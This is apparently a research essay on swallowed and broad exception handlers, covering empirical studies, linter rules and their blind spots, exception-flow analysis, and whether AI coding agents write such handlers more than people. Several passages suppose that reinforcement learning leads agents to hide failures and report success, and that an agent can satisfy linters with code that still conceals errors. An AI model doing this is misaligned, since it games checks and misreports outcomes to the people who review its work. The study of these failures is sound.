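A broader comparison gives some reason to expect the habit in every language. Jakobus, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting exception handling code across languages*, studied 50 projects in C++, JavaScript, PHP, Java and C# and found that handlers were simple in all five languages. They also found large differences in how often programmers wrote handlers and in handler length.

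Those differences make it risky to borrow a baseline from another language. If 45% of the handlers in an agent's Python code were broad, that rate would be higher than in every Java project that de Pádua and Shang examined, but just below the lowest C# rate. None of these studies gives a human rate for Python, so a researcher would have to measure comparable human code with the same tool to tell whether 45% was unusual.

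### How copying would show up in measurements

If agents copy people, similar shares of their handlers should swallow exceptions when they work in the same language on similar tasks. The share per handler is the right measure for this purpose, because the number of swallowed exceptions in a given amount of code depends on two things:

swallowing handlers per 1,000 lines = handlers per 1,000 lines × share of handlers that swallow

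Suppose that people write 10 exception handlers per 1,000 lines and agents write 30, and that 20% of the handlers in each group swallow the exception. The agents' code then contains six swallowing handlers per 1,000 lines, and the human code contains two. Copying people would explain the equal shares, but not why agents write three times as many handlers. Karpathy's complaint is largely about that excess, so an equal share per handler would not show that agents are only repeating a human habit.

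The age of the human code also matters. Maintainers of a mature project have had years to remove bad handlers, while an agent's patch is new. Comparing the two could make agents look worse than people even if both write bad handlers equally often in their first drafts. Newly written human code would be a fairer baseline.

The copying view also implies that a model trained only to predict text should already swallow exceptions about as often as people do, and that RL should change the rate little. A large rise after RL would count against copying as the main cause.

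Finding the habit before RL would not rule out the RL explanation, however, because RL needs some examples to reinforce. Suppose a model copies the Java rate of 12.4% and writes one handler in each of eight attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one handler is empty is:

1 − (1 − 0.124)^8 = 65%

At the JavaScript rate of 22.4%, the chance is 87%. Agents could therefore learn the handlers from human code and RL could make them more common, so the change in the rate matters more than its starting level.

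A researcher could also test whether an agent copies nearby code by asking it to add the same feature to two versions of a project. The versions would differ only in their existing exception handlers, which would be empty in one and re-raise the exception in the other. An agent that copies nearby code should write more empty handlers in the version that already has them. If the agent swallowed exceptions equally often in both, its habit would not depend on nearby code, although it might still have learned the habit from public code as a whole.

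## The view that most swallowed exceptions are harmless or deliberate

Many programmers would dispute the assumption, shared by the two explanations so far, that a swallowed exception is a fault that needs explaining. Some failures don't affect the rest of the program, and catching them silently is good design, whether a person or an agent writes the handler. If most swallowed exceptions are of this kind, finding one is weak evidence of a problem.

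### Rules that respected projects break

*Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling* (Monperrus, Germain de Montauzan and colleagues, 2014) compared the advice of well-known engineers with the source code of 32 Java packages. All 32 broke the rules "Empty Catch Blocks are Bad" and "Do not Catch Generic Exceptions". In Tomcat, a widely used web server, 309 of the 2,348 handlers were empty and 475 caught Exception. In Eclipse JDT Core, which also had the most empty handlers in de Pádua and Shang's study, 423 of the 1,430 handlers were empty, but the programmers had put a comment in every empty one.

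The researchers then read dozens of empty handlers, picked at random, and found several uses that they considered good design. One is to fall back on a default, as in this Python version of their example:

```python
port = 8080
try:
    port = load_port_from_config()
except Exception:
    pass
open_socket(port)
```

Another is to try a better method and keep the result of a simpler one if the better one fails. A third, which they call resilience, lets one action fail without stopping the application. In Eclipse, for instance, a background loop that sorts a list ignores any exception and keeps running. They conclude that an empty handler is appropriate when the whole application's state is still correct after the exception.

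The paper justifies some broad handlers on grounds of resilience, and others because they leave callers with only one type of exception to deal with. For example, one Tomcat method wraps its whole body in a try block, catches Exception and throws a JasperException with the original attached. This handler is as broad as the one that returned a price of 0, but it doesn't swallow the exception.

These examples show that good uses exist, but not how common they are, because Monperrus and colleagues do not report what share of the handlers they read were justified. They also rely on the argument that so many expert developers are unlikely to be wrong. Some of their good uses, though deliberate, still hide failures. If a typo makes the configuration file unreadable, the program above opens port 8080 without reporting that it ignored the setting.

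### Four legitimate uses

The following handlers are common in Python, and each is reasonable in the right place.

```python
# Closing a resource during cleanup
try:
    cursor.close()
except Exception:
    pass

# Optional import
try:
    import matplotlib
except ImportError:
    matplotlib = None    # the shop runs without price charts

# Top-level loop of a server
while True:
    request = next_request()
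    try:
        reply = handle(request)
    except Exception:
        log.exception("request failed")
        reply = server_error()
    send(reply)

# Best-effort telemetry
try:
    metrics.count("price_lookup")
except Exception:
    pass
```

If closing the cursor fails, the program already has the price. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0016*, a guideline for secure Python code, lets programmers suppress exceptions while closing files, sockets or threads, provided that this does not affect what the program does later. That condition matters when the program has been writing to a file, because Python may write the last of the data only when it closes the file, and a failure then can leave the file incomplete.

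When the optional import fails, the code turns off charts, which the shop can do without. But Python also raises ImportError when an installed library is broken, so staff who expect charts may not find out why they are missing.

In the server loop, the broad handler stops one bad request from taking the shop offline and sends the client an error reply. A search for "except Exception" would find this handler, even though it doesn't hide the failure from the client.

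Telemetry is data that a program collects about its own operation, such as how often it looks up a price. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data, forbids its libraries to throw unhandled exceptions while a program is running. This rule assumes that users would rather lose some measurements than have the library disrupt their application. That assumption would be wrong for a shop that used the counts to bill its customers.

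### Few bug reports blame empty handlers

If swallowed exceptions did much damage, many reported bugs should trace back to them. *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs* (Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik, 2015) examined bug reports from Tomcat and two components of Eclipse. A keyword search returned 2,519 reports, and reading them turned up 220 bugs that exception handling had caused. Only two of these came from an empty handler and three from a broad one, whereas 57 came from a missing handler. In at least ten cases, programmers used empty handlers in their fixes.

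Ebert and colleagues also surveyed 154 developers, whose recollections gave a different picture. Of the 113 who described exception-handling bugs they had fixed, 19 mentioned empty handlers, and one called swallowed exceptions "the worst problem that I used to find". An Eclipse developer was less concerned, reporting that a new part of the system swallowed stray exceptions by design and that tracing them was "a teensy bit annoying". The survey does not give a reliable rate either, because developers may be more likely to remember the bugs that took longest to find.

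The figure of two covers only empty handlers, which is a narrow category. The paper gives an example of an exception-handling bug in Eclipse, where a handler only logged the exception and the fix was to show the user an error message. The original handler swallowed the exception but was not empty, so a count of empty handlers leaves it out. Such a count also leaves out many Tomcat handlers that re-raise two very serious types of error and silently drop everything else.

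### When ignored errors bring down a system

The best evidence against the harmless view comes from distributed data systems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 92% of these, the software had detected and signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

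Swallowing accounts for a minority of the 92%, as the breakdown shows.

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too broad a type and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| Another mistake that any test reaching the faulty code would expose | 23% |
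| A complex mistake in error handling | 34% |
| Something other than incorrect error handling | 8% |

About 12 of the 48 failures therefore involved an ignored error. In one, HBase was splitting a table section that had grown too large. It had already removed the old section's record when a fault in the file system raised an exception. The handler logged "split failed" and carried on, although the new sections did not exist, and users lost data. The fix was to retry the split. Developers had logged all but one of the ignored errors in this group, but the log entries did not prevent the damage.

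The 8% in the second row had the opposite problem, in that the handler reacted too strongly to an error. In HDFS, a handler was meant to shut down a storage machine if it had the wrong software version, but it also caught every other exception. When the central server had a brief fault, the handler shut down all the storage machines. A broad handler that quietly retried would have done less harm.

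Yuan and colleagues started from failures, so their percentages of catastrophes that involved a bad handler do not show how often a bad handler causes a catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that programs handled correctly.

The paper's checker, Aspirator, gives a rough idea of how common dangerous handlers are. It reads compiled Java code one instruction at a time and finds the handler for each exception an instruction can raise. It warns about a handler that is empty, only logs, or contains "TODO" or "FIXME". It also warns when a handler shuts the program down and its exception type is general enough to catch several more specific exceptions.

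Aspirator allows for some legitimate uses. It doesn't warn about an empty handler if the try block sets a variable and the code just after the handler checks it. The researchers also configured it to skip missing-file exceptions and exceptions from methods that close resources, clean up or shut down. Under these rules it would still warn about the port example, because the program uses the port without checking whether the setting loaded.

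Aspirator would have caught 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. The researchers then ran it on nine distributed systems containing 36,745 handlers, and it gave 615 warnings. They judged 121 to be bugs, meaning the handler could definitely lead to a failure if the exception occurred. Another 115 were false alarms. The remaining 379 were "bad practices", whose consequences they could not determine without knowing the system better.

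The definite bugs amount to about one for every 300 handlers. That is a minimum, since Aspirator looks for only a few patterns and most of its warnings were classed as undetermined. The researchers reported 171 problems to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

Some of the bugs resembled legitimate cases of swallowing an exception. When HBase failed to release the lock on a table, it only logged the error. Releasing a lock looks like routine cleanup, but this failure could hang every server using that table. Another HBase handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". It guarded code that built a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus one. At the largest possible timestamp, the addition overflows, so the range ends before it starts and the code raises an exception. Ignoring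 that exception could have lost data.

### Which patterns go with later defects

Bug reports and outages show what went wrong in particular cases. De Pádua and Shang (2018), in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects*, asked instead whether files with suspect handlers have more bugs of any kind. They examined two Java projects, Hadoop and Hibernate, and one C# project, Umbraco, and kept only the files that contained exception handling. For each project they fitted logistic regression models of this form:

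log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a file has at least one defect after release, each x is a measurement of the file on a logarithmic scale, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. A basic model used measurements such as the file's size and how often programmers had changed it. De Pádua and Shang then added measurements of 17 bad practices in handlers and checked whether the model fitted better.

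On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit improved only slightly in the Java projects, from 0.33 to 0.35 in Hadoop and from 0.21 to 0.23 in Hibernate. It doubled in Umbraco, but only from 0.09 to 0.18. Only four of the 17 practices had a statistically significant association with defects in any project, and empty handlers were not among them. Empty handlers may still be associated with defects, because the procedure discards some overlapping measurements before it fits the model.

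The table lists the four significant practices and, below them, three results from a separate model of how exceptions travel through the code. The effect is the change in the predicted probability of a defect when a measurement rises 10% above its average and the others stay at their averages. A larger Wald χ² means the measurement contributes more to the model.

| Measurement | Project | Wald χ² | Effect |
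|---|---|---|---|
| Broad handlers, grouped with the number and length of handlers | Umbraco | 14.82 | +10.5% |
| "Dummy" handlers, which deal with the exception only superficially | Umbraco | 7.58 | +2.9% |
| "Dummy" handlers | Hibernate | 4.69 | +0.8% |
| Handlers that ignore an interrupted thread | Hadoop | 12.79 | +1.4% |
| Handlers that log an exception and also re-raise it | Hadoop | 4.44 | +0.3% |
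| Exceptions that a handler logs | Hadoop | 14.78 | +2.9% |
| Exceptions that a handler wraps in a new one and raises | Hibernate | 5.84 | −2.9% |
| Exceptions caught by their specific type | Hadoop | 15.82 | +7.5% |

For comparison, the effect of size and complexity in Hadoop was +7.8% in the model with the bad practices. The largest effect in the table is hard to interpret because the broad handlers in Umbraco were so closely correlated with the number and length of handlers that they count as one measurement in the model. The effect might only mean that files with more error handling of any kind have more defects.

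Two of the results fit the usual advice, since logging was associated with more defects in Hadoop and re-raising with fewer in Hibernate. The last row does not fit it, because Hadoop files that caught more exceptions by their specific type had more defects, so narrow handlers are not a reliable sign of safe code. De Pádua and Shang do not claim that any of these practices causes defects. In a 2021 review of the study, Wilson welcomed a short list of patterns worth checking but wanted the work repeated on more projects and in Python.

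### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Empty handlers caused two of the 220 bugs that Ebert and colleagues found, while ignored errors caused a quarter of the catastrophic failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample. Much of the gap arises because Yuan and colleagues count a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it, and nearly all of their cases were of this kind. Few if any of these would count as empty handlers under Ebert and colleagues' stricter category. The samples also differ. Ebert and colleagues cover bugs of every severity in a web server and a programming tool, while Yuan and colleagues cover the worst failures of systems built to keep data safe and available.

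Swallowed exceptions may also be rare in bug reports because they leave no traceback, which makes them hard to trace. Ebert and colleagues generally classed a report with too little information as unrelated to exception handling. They think many such bugs probably go undetected, and 70% of the developers they surveyed worked in organisations with no specific tests for exception-handling code. *ExChain*, which presents a tool for diagnosing failures in online services, lists two features that make a failure hard to diagnose, among others: silent handling without logging, and a long gap between the original exception and the visible symptom.

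Other samples can miss silent failures for the same reason. In *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Chen, Dou and colleagues examined 210 bugs in six systems and attributed 41% to overly general exception handling. They accepted only reports with a full stack trace, which silent failures often don't produce. De Pádua and Shang counted only defects that somebody had reported and fixed.

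We infer from these facts that bug databases undercount swallowed exceptions. None of the studies measured how many are missing, so the undercount could be large or small.

The cases also suggest that the harm from swallowing an exception depends on what the failed operation was supposed to guarantee. Users rely on HBase to preserve their data when it splits a table, but they rely on Eclipse only to get the order right when it sorts a list in the background. This too is an inference from individual examples. Testing it would require grouping handlers by what their operations guarantee, making those operations fail, and comparing the damage.

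### What a count of handlers says about an agent

The number of broad handlers in an agent's code does not show whether the code hides failures. Suppose two agents each add ten handlers for Exception to the shop's code. One agent's handlers all raise PriceUnavailable with the original exception attached, and the other's all return 0. Only the second agent's code hides failures. A low count can also mislead, because a single empty handler around the code that saves an order can do more harm than ten around telemetry.

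A comment doesn't settle whether a handler is safe, either. The comments in Eclipse JDT Core suggest that its programmers left the handlers empty on purpose, but such comments can be wrong, as "Will never happen" was. An agent can also write an explanation like this as easily as it writes the handler.

The rates from established Java projects may not apply to agents, since none of these studies examined code written by agents. If agents misjudge what an operation guarantees more often than experienced maintainers do, a larger share of their handlers will be harmful, even if the code looks the same as a person's.

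## What static analysis can and cannot see

Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, offers two ways to search thousands of files for harmful exception handlers. Syntax rules match the shape of a handler, while exception-flow analysis works out which exceptions could reach it. Neither method checks whether a caller can tell a failure from a genuine result, and several common ways of hiding a failure involve no handler at all.

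### How a syntax rule works

A syntax rule begins with a parser, which turns the text of a program into a tree. For the version of get_price that silently returns 0, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
try statement
    guarded code
        call cursor.execute(...)
        return cursor.fetchone()[0]
    handler
        type: Exception
        body
            return 0
```

A linter is a program that tests each node of the tree against many such rules. A rule against broad handlers checks the handler's type, and a rule against empty handlers checks its body. Neither check requires knowing what cursor.execute does, so a linter can check one file quickly without looking at the rest of the project.

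The rule ESLint's *no-empty* shows how little such a test involves. ESLint is a linter for JavaScript, and the rule's source code, by ESLint's creator Zakas, treats each block of code between braces as follows:

1. If the block contains a statement, accept it.
2. If the block is the body of a function, accept it.
3. If the block belongs to a catch and the project has chosen to allow empty ones, accept it.
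4. If the block contains a comment, accept it.
5. Otherwise, report it.

The fourth step exists because programmers can use a comment to explain that the program should continue despite the error. But the rule checks only that a comment exists. When it reports a block, it also offers a ready-made edit that inserts the comment "/* empty */", which silences the warning.

The second step has a less obvious effect. JavaScript programs often handle the failure of a slow operation by passing a function to a method called catch, and that function may be empty:

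```javascript
// Reported
try { await saveOrder(order); } catch (err) { }

// Not reported
await saveOrder(order).catch(() => { });
```

Both lines discard the failure to save an order. The rule accepts the second because the empty block is a function body.

### Rules in current use

The table lists rules from five tools. Pylint and Ruff are linters for Python, PMD checks Java, and CodeQL is GitHub's analyser for several languages. The last column refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. CWE-390 covers code that detects an error and takes no action, and CWE-396 covers handlers for a generic exception type.

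| Rule | What it reports | What escapes it | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint bare-except (W0702), Ruff bare-except (E722) | A Python handler that names no type | A handler that names any type, even Exception | 390 |
| Pylint broad-exception-caught (W0718) | A handler for Exception | A handler for a more specific type | 396 |
| Ruff blind-except (BLE001) | A handler for Exception or BaseException | A bare except; a handler that re-raises the exception or logs it with its traceback | 396 |
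| Ruff try-except-pass (S110) | A handler that contains only "pass" | A handler with any other statement | 390 |
| PMD EmptyCatchBlock | An empty Java handler | If the project chooses, one with a comment or with an exception variable named "ignored" | 390 |
| ESLint no-empty | An empty JavaScript block | A block with a comment; if the project chooses, every catch block | 390 |
| CodeQL Empty except | An empty Python handler | A handler that returns a fallback value | 390 |
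| CodeQL Except block handles 'BaseException' | A bare except, or a handler for BaseException | A handler for Exception | 396 |

CodeQL's developers assigned the CWE numbers in the last two rows. OpenSSF's *CWE-390* lists the bare-except rules under that number, and the other numbers follow from the CWE definitions. CWE-390 covers errors that are detected but not acted on, so it fits bare handlers only loosely, since they may take plenty of action. CodeQL's *Except block handles 'BaseException'* puts them under CWE-396, which covers catching generic exceptions and fits better. Neither category clearly covers a handler that catches `OperationalError` and returns 0, because the handler names a specific exception type and takes an action, even though the action is wrong.

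An empty handler can be dangerous even if it catches only a narrow exception type. CodeQL's *Empty except* rule gives the example of a program that tries to give up its administrator privileges, ignores a SecurityError and keeps running with full privileges. CodeQL rates the rule's precision as high, which is plausible if an alarm is correct whenever it finds an empty handler. High precision is harder to achieve if the alarm must find a bug. Only about a fifth of Aspirator's warnings, for example, proved to be definite bugs.

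The project options in the table also affect measurement, because two projects with identical handlers can get different counts from the same rule. PMD suggests that projects wanting a less strict check exempt the variable name "ignored", and Checkstyle, another Java tool, has a similar setting.

Results also depend on the tool's version. Ruff's BLE001 rule missed handlers that list several types, such as "except (ValueError, Exception)", until *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples* fixed the problem. Ruff's documentation once said that BLE001 also caught bare handlers, but it does not, so a researcher who counts broad handlers in Python with BLE001 alone will still leave out every bare except.

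### Repairs that leave the failure hidden

Ruff's rule against blind exception handlers exempts those that log the exception. *blind-except (BLE001)*, by Ruff's maker Astral, explains that logging is "a common pattern for propagating exception traces". Astral extended the exemption to more logging methods in version 0.16.0, released in July 2026. But if a handler logs the exception and returns 0, the calling function still receives 0 instead of the error.

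The same release made BLE001 much more widely used. Ruff now enables 413 rules by default, up from 59. The old defaults covered bare handlers but not handlers for Exception. Willison (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, describes running the new version on sqlite-utils, a Python project with an extensive test suite. Ruff reported 1,618 problems and corrected 1,538 of them automatically. BLE001 was among the rules behind the remaining 80, and one of its warnings concerned this code, shown here in simplified form:

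```python
try:
    db.execute("select * from pragma_function_list()")
    return True
except Exception:
    return False
```

This function appears to test whether the database supports a feature, so its callers probably want it to return False when the query fails. Willison gave the upgrade to a coding agent and does not say how the agent dealt with this warning. A call to logging.exception would have satisfied the rule without changing the return value.

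Other rules recommend repairs that have the same limitation. The correct example in Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718* catches ImportError instead of Exception but still sets the missing module to None. This is an improvement because unrelated errors now get through, but the expected error is handled as before. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* suggests logging the exception, as does Astral's *try-except-continue (S112)* for a loop that skips an item after a failure.

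The S110 rule, which flags exception handlers that do nothing, comes from Bandit, a security scanner for Python. In *try_except_pass.py*, a file of examples for testing the rule, Bandit's developers label a bare handler "good" if it assigns a fallback value and "silly, but ok" if it contains "pass" followed by an assignment. These labels describe only what S110 should report, and a rule against bare handlers would flag both. Still, they show that a handler can avoid S110 by supplying a made-up value, which is often harder to notice than doing nothing.

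Ruff also has a style rule that moves swallowed exceptions out of sight of its other rules. According to Ruff's *Improve help message clarity (SIM105)*, it tells programmers to replace a try block whose handler only passes with this shorter form:

```python
with contextlib.suppress(ValueError):
    quantity = int(text)
```

The program behaves as it did before, but no "except" remains for BLE001 or S110 to match.

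### How exception-flow analysis works

A syntax rule treats every handler for Exception alike, whether the guarded code can fail in one way or in forty. Exception-flow analysis estimates what can actually go wrong. For every function, it computes the set of exception types that can escape to the caller, and then carries those sets up the call graph, a map of which functions call which. In outline:

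```
escapes[f] = empty set, for every function f

repeat until no set changes:
    for each function f:
        escapes[f] = flow(body of f)

flow(block):
    out = empty set
    for each statement s in block:
        if s raises an exception of type E:
            add E to out
        if s calls a function g:
            add escapes[g] to out
            (for a library function, add its documented exceptions)
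        if s is a try statement:
            remaining = flow(guarded code of s)
            for each handler h of s, in order:
                caught[h] = types in remaining that equal
                            h.type or descend from it
                remaining = remaining - caught[h]
                add flow(body of h) to out
                if h re-raises the exception:
                    add caught[h] to out
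            add remaining to out
    return out
```

The analysis has to repeat because functions can call one another in circles. Each round can only add types to the sets, and a program has a finite number of types, so the process ends. The analyser then compares each handler with what reaches it:

- If caught[h] is empty, the handler is unreachable.
- If caught[h] contains a type below h.type in the hierarchy, the handler is an over-catch.
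- If any types remain after the last handler, the try statement leaves them unhandled.

Consider a function that calls the version of get_price with no handler:

```python
def price_or_zero(cursor, item_id):
    try:
        return get_price(cursor, item_id)
    except DatabaseError:
        return 0
```

Suppose the documentation lists OperationalError and ProgrammingError as the exceptions that cursor.execute can raise. Both types descend from DatabaseError. The analysis proceeds as follows:

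1. get_price has no handler, so escapes[get_price] = {OperationalError, ProgrammingError}.
2. Both types therefore reach the handler in price_or_zero.
3. Both match DatabaseError, so caught = {OperationalError, ProgrammingError} and nothing remains.
4. Both are narrower than DatabaseError, so the analyser reports an over-catch.

None of the syntax rules in the table reports this handler, because it isn't empty and they don't check for DatabaseError. The analyser can also list the two exceptions, so a reviewer can see that the handler will hide a misspelled table name as well as a dropped connection.

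Results from de Pádua and Shang suggest that syntax rules miss many cases like this one. In Hadoop HDFS, a file storage system, 12.5% of handlers were over-catches but only 2.2% caught a generic type, so at least four-fifths of the over-catches caught a more specific type. Among over-catching handlers, 60% in Java and 84% in C# over-caught more than one exception flow, and one handler over-caught 43.

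Narrowing the handler in price_or_zero to OperationalError would remove the over-catch, so ProgrammingError would reach the caller and somebody would find the misspelling. But the function would still return 0 whenever the connection dropped, and exception-flow analysis would have nothing left to report about that handler.

### Why Python and JavaScript are harder

The analysis is limited by the sets of exceptions it starts from. De Pádua and Shang drew on four sources: explicit throw statements, documentation in the code, documentation for libraries, and the compiler's "binding information" about the exceptions that methods declare. Binding information was not available for C#, because C# methods do not declare their exceptions.

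In the median Java project, the study's tool judged 20% of handlers unreachable, meaning it found nothing in the guarded code that they would catch. In the median C# project, the share was 59%. Missing information probably explains much of the difference, though C# programmers may also write more needless handlers. Most C# handlers in the study named a generic type, and a handler for Exception can only appear unreachable if the tool finds no exceptions at all in the guarded code.

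Python has the same gap, and its function parameters often have no declared type, so an analyser may be unable to determine what `cursor` is, let alone what `cursor.execute` can raise. If it assumes that unknown calls raise nothing, the handler appears unreachable. If it assumes that they can raise anything, it has no definite set of exceptions to compare with the handler's type, so it can't determine whether `Exception` is too wide.

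CodeQL's *Module Exceptions* describes the compromises its developers made for Python. The analysis assumes that a call to an unidentified object can raise anything, unless the call is to something named "read" or "write", in which case it assumes an IOError. It counts a TypeError only where the code explicitly raises or catches one, because almost every line of Python could raise a TypeError and counting them all would make the results of little use.

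That assumption hides a real failure in the price lookup. If no item has the requested number, fetchone returns None, and taking the first element of None raises a TypeError. Under CodeQL's assumptions, the set computed for get_price omits this exception, so an analyst relying on that set would not know that a handler for Exception would swallow the TypeError.

JavaScript presents a different problem, because a handler doesn't declare which type it accepts. Every catch block receives everything, including values that are not error objects, since a program can throw a plain string or number. There is no declared type to compare with the guarded code. Programmers who want a narrow handler have to write the test inside it:

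```javascript
try {
    price = await fetchPrice(itemId);
} catch (err) {
    if (!(err instanceof NetworkError)) throw err;
    price = cachedPrice;
}
```

An analyser would have to interpret that condition to tell that the handler is narrow. Java has a milder version of the problem because its methods must declare checked exceptions but not runtime exceptions such as `NullPointerException`.

### One tool for three languages

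*Exception Miner* avoids these difficulties by relying on syntax. Souza and colleagues designed the tool for projects that mix Java, TypeScript and Python, so that teams need not configure a separate linter for each language. The user supplies a list of GitHub repositories and languages. The tool downloads the code, parses each file with the tree-sitter library, runs a set of queries on each syntax tree and collects the matches in a table.

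To find nested try blocks, for example, the tool runs a query that collects all the try statements under a node, and a short function then checks whether any of them contains more than two others. This check works in any language once someone has written the query for that language. In Python and Java, the tool looks for handlers that do nothing or log too little. In TypeScript, its patterns include handlers that never use the error they caught.

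The TypeScript pattern comes closer to detecting concealment than a search for empty blocks does, because it matches a handler that discards the error and returns 0. It doesn't match a handler that prints the error and then returns 0. But it does match one that throws a new error without mentioning the original, which loses the cause but still reports the failure to the caller.

In the 11 projects that Souza and colleagues examined, swallowed exceptions accounted for 2,286 pattern matches in Java, or 47% of the Java total. Another 1,196 matches were handlers that wrapped an exception and lost its details, and 400 were broad handlers. One handler can match several patterns, so it may be counted more than once. The researchers don't report checking the matches by hand, so the tool's precision and recall are unknown.

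The four projects with no problematic patterns in Java are written in TypeScript and Python, according to the paper's project list, so a search for Java handlers had nothing to find in them. The paper nevertheless interprets the zeros as a sign of better exception handling.

The tool would still be useful for collecting exception handlers from people's code and agents' code, because a comparison within one language would apply the same definitions to both groups.

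### Nine ways to hide the same failure

Suppose the shop now gets its prices from an outside service, but its access key has expired, so the service replies with an error message and no price. Each row of the table shows a different way to hide that failure. In the rows that use a try block or "suppress", the guarded code reads reply["price"], which raises a KeyError because the reply has no such entry. The last column shows the result of applying the rules above, as their developers document them.

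| Method | Code | What the program continues with | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare except with pass | `except: pass` | The starting price, 0 | Pylint W0702; Ruff E722 and S110; both CodeQL rules |
| Broad handler, empty dictionary | `except Exception: return {}` | An item with no details | Pylint W0718; Ruff BLE001 |
| Narrow handler, fallback value | `except KeyError: return 0` | A price of 0 | None |
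| Log, then report success | `except Exception: logging.exception("no price"); return "ok"` | "ok", with the old price still in place | Pylint W0718 |
| Suppression without a handler | `with suppress(Exception): price = reply["price"]` | The starting price, 0 | None |
| Dictionary lookup with a default | `reply.get("price", 0)` | A price of 0 | None |
| Attribute check | `reply.price if hasattr(reply, "price") else 0` | A price of 0 | None |
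| JavaScript's ?? operator | `reply.price ?? 0` | A price of 0 | None |
| Shell command that discards errors | `price=$(get-price 7 2>/dev/null)` | An empty price | None |

(The ?? operator supplies the value on its right when the one on its left is missing. In the shell example, "2>/dev/null" throws away the error message. Unless the script's writer has told it to stop on errors, it continues, and shell arithmetic treats the empty price as 0.)

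Six of the nine methods trigger none of the rules. Five of those six involve neither a broad handler nor a broad exception type, so a stricter definition of "broad" would not catch them. Exception-flow analysis adds little, because the KeyError handler exactly matches the guarded code and would not be flagged, while the lookup with a default and the ?? operator raise no exception to trace.

A coding agent told to clear every linter warning could replace a broad handler that returns 0 with `reply.get("price", 0)`, which is shorter and passes every rule in the table, but the customer would still pay nothing. So if the number of broad handlers drops after a change of prompt or a new round of training, that is weak evidence that the agent has stopped hiding failures. The same caution applies to any study that counts matches in agents' code, as Parris does with a rule-based scanner.

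### What a rule for concealment would need

A better rule would start from the points where an operation can fail, whether or not the code there contains a handler. From each one, it would follow the failure path, meaning the statements that run after the operation has failed. It would then report the path if two conditions held:

```
the path does not raise an exception, and
either it returns a value that the function can also return
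       after success,
    or it returns or records a success status
```

Checking whether a handler re-raises is the easiest part, and BLE001 already does a version of this. The check would pass the handler that raises PriceUnavailable, however broad the exception type it catches. OpenSSF similarly advises that Python handlers should either recover from the problem or pass the exception on with more information.

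Comparing return values takes more work, because the analyser would have to collect what the function returns when it succeeds and check whether the fallback could be one of those values. get_price returns numbers when it succeeds, and 0 is a number, so the rule would report the handler, the default lookup and the ?? operator. It would also report an empty dictionary from a function that normally returns dictionaries. A fallback of None is harder to judge, because its meaning may appear only in the documentation, or nowhere.

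Success statuses vary between projects. One program returns "ok", another returns True, and a command-line tool exits with code 0. Somebody would have to list the forms a project uses, and the analyser would have to follow them through functions that combine several results.

A rule this broad would also raise many false alarms. Suppose a project contains 500 lookups with a default, and ten of them hide a failure. A rule that reported all 500 would have perfect recall but only 2% precision, and programmers would soon turn it off. Comparing return values would remove some false alarms, but many legitimate defaults look the same as real data, such as an empty string for a customer with no middle name.

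Some cases can't be settled from the shape of the code, however detailed the rule. This function saves an order and then updates a counter:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        orders.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("insert failed")
    try:
        metrics.count("order")
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("count failed")
    return "ok"
```

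Both handlers catch the same exception type, have the same structure and are followed by "ok". BLE001 accepts both because they log the traceback, while Pylint's rule reports both. If the insertion fails, the customer receives a confirmation for an order that does not exist, but if the counter fails, "ok" is still true because the shop has the order. To report only the handler around the insertion, a human or language-model reviewer has to know that callers rely on the function to save the order but not to count it.

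## Whether agents write more of these handlers than people do

Whether agents appear to write more broad exception handlers than people can depend on the denominator. Suppose a person's file contains four handlers, one of them broad, and an agent's file contains eight, two of them broad. The agent's file has twice as many broad handlers, but a quarter of the handlers are broad in both files. If the agent's file is also twice as long, the number of broad handlers per thousand lines is the same too.

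*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares code from language models with human answers to the same tasks on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Error handling appears in 31% of the model samples and 8% of the human ones, but the model samples average 50 lines and the human ones 14. Adjusted for length, the nearly fourfold difference almost disappears, with about 6.3 samples containing error handling per thousand lines for the models and 5.9 for people. Many of the human answers are fragments that leave the rest of the program to the reader.

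Whether agents or people have the higher rate can depend on the unit of measurement. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents in 81 projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents changed logging code less often than people did, but when they did change it, they logged more densely.

### What the AIRA scanner counts

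Parris built the AIRA scanner to look for the kinds of failure that the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis predicts. It has 15 checks for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and runs 13 of them automatically.

Two checks are the most relevant to swallowed exceptions. C01 flags code that reports success after a critical operation has failed, like the function that logged "persist_failed" and returned "ok". C03 flags code that swallows exceptions or otherwise neutralises them. Parris suggests that code failing both checks often conceals failures outright, because it swallows the exception and then returns a success signal. Another check, C06, flags functions that return None both when something is absent and when the operation failed.

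The scanner also rates each finding's severity as high for clear concealment, medium for risky ambiguity, and low for fallbacks that may be acceptable in context. Parris reports findings per file, not per handler.

### Three studies with one scanner

Parris first scanned six business systems that developers were building with AI tools. The scan covered 1,643 files and produced 4,120 findings. C03 accounted for 1,239 of them, more than any other check. The scan had no human code for comparison, and the hypothesis had come from these same systems. Parris also left out a seventh system because many of its known errors had already been repaired. The result shows that the pattern was common in those six systems, but not that it is typical of agents.

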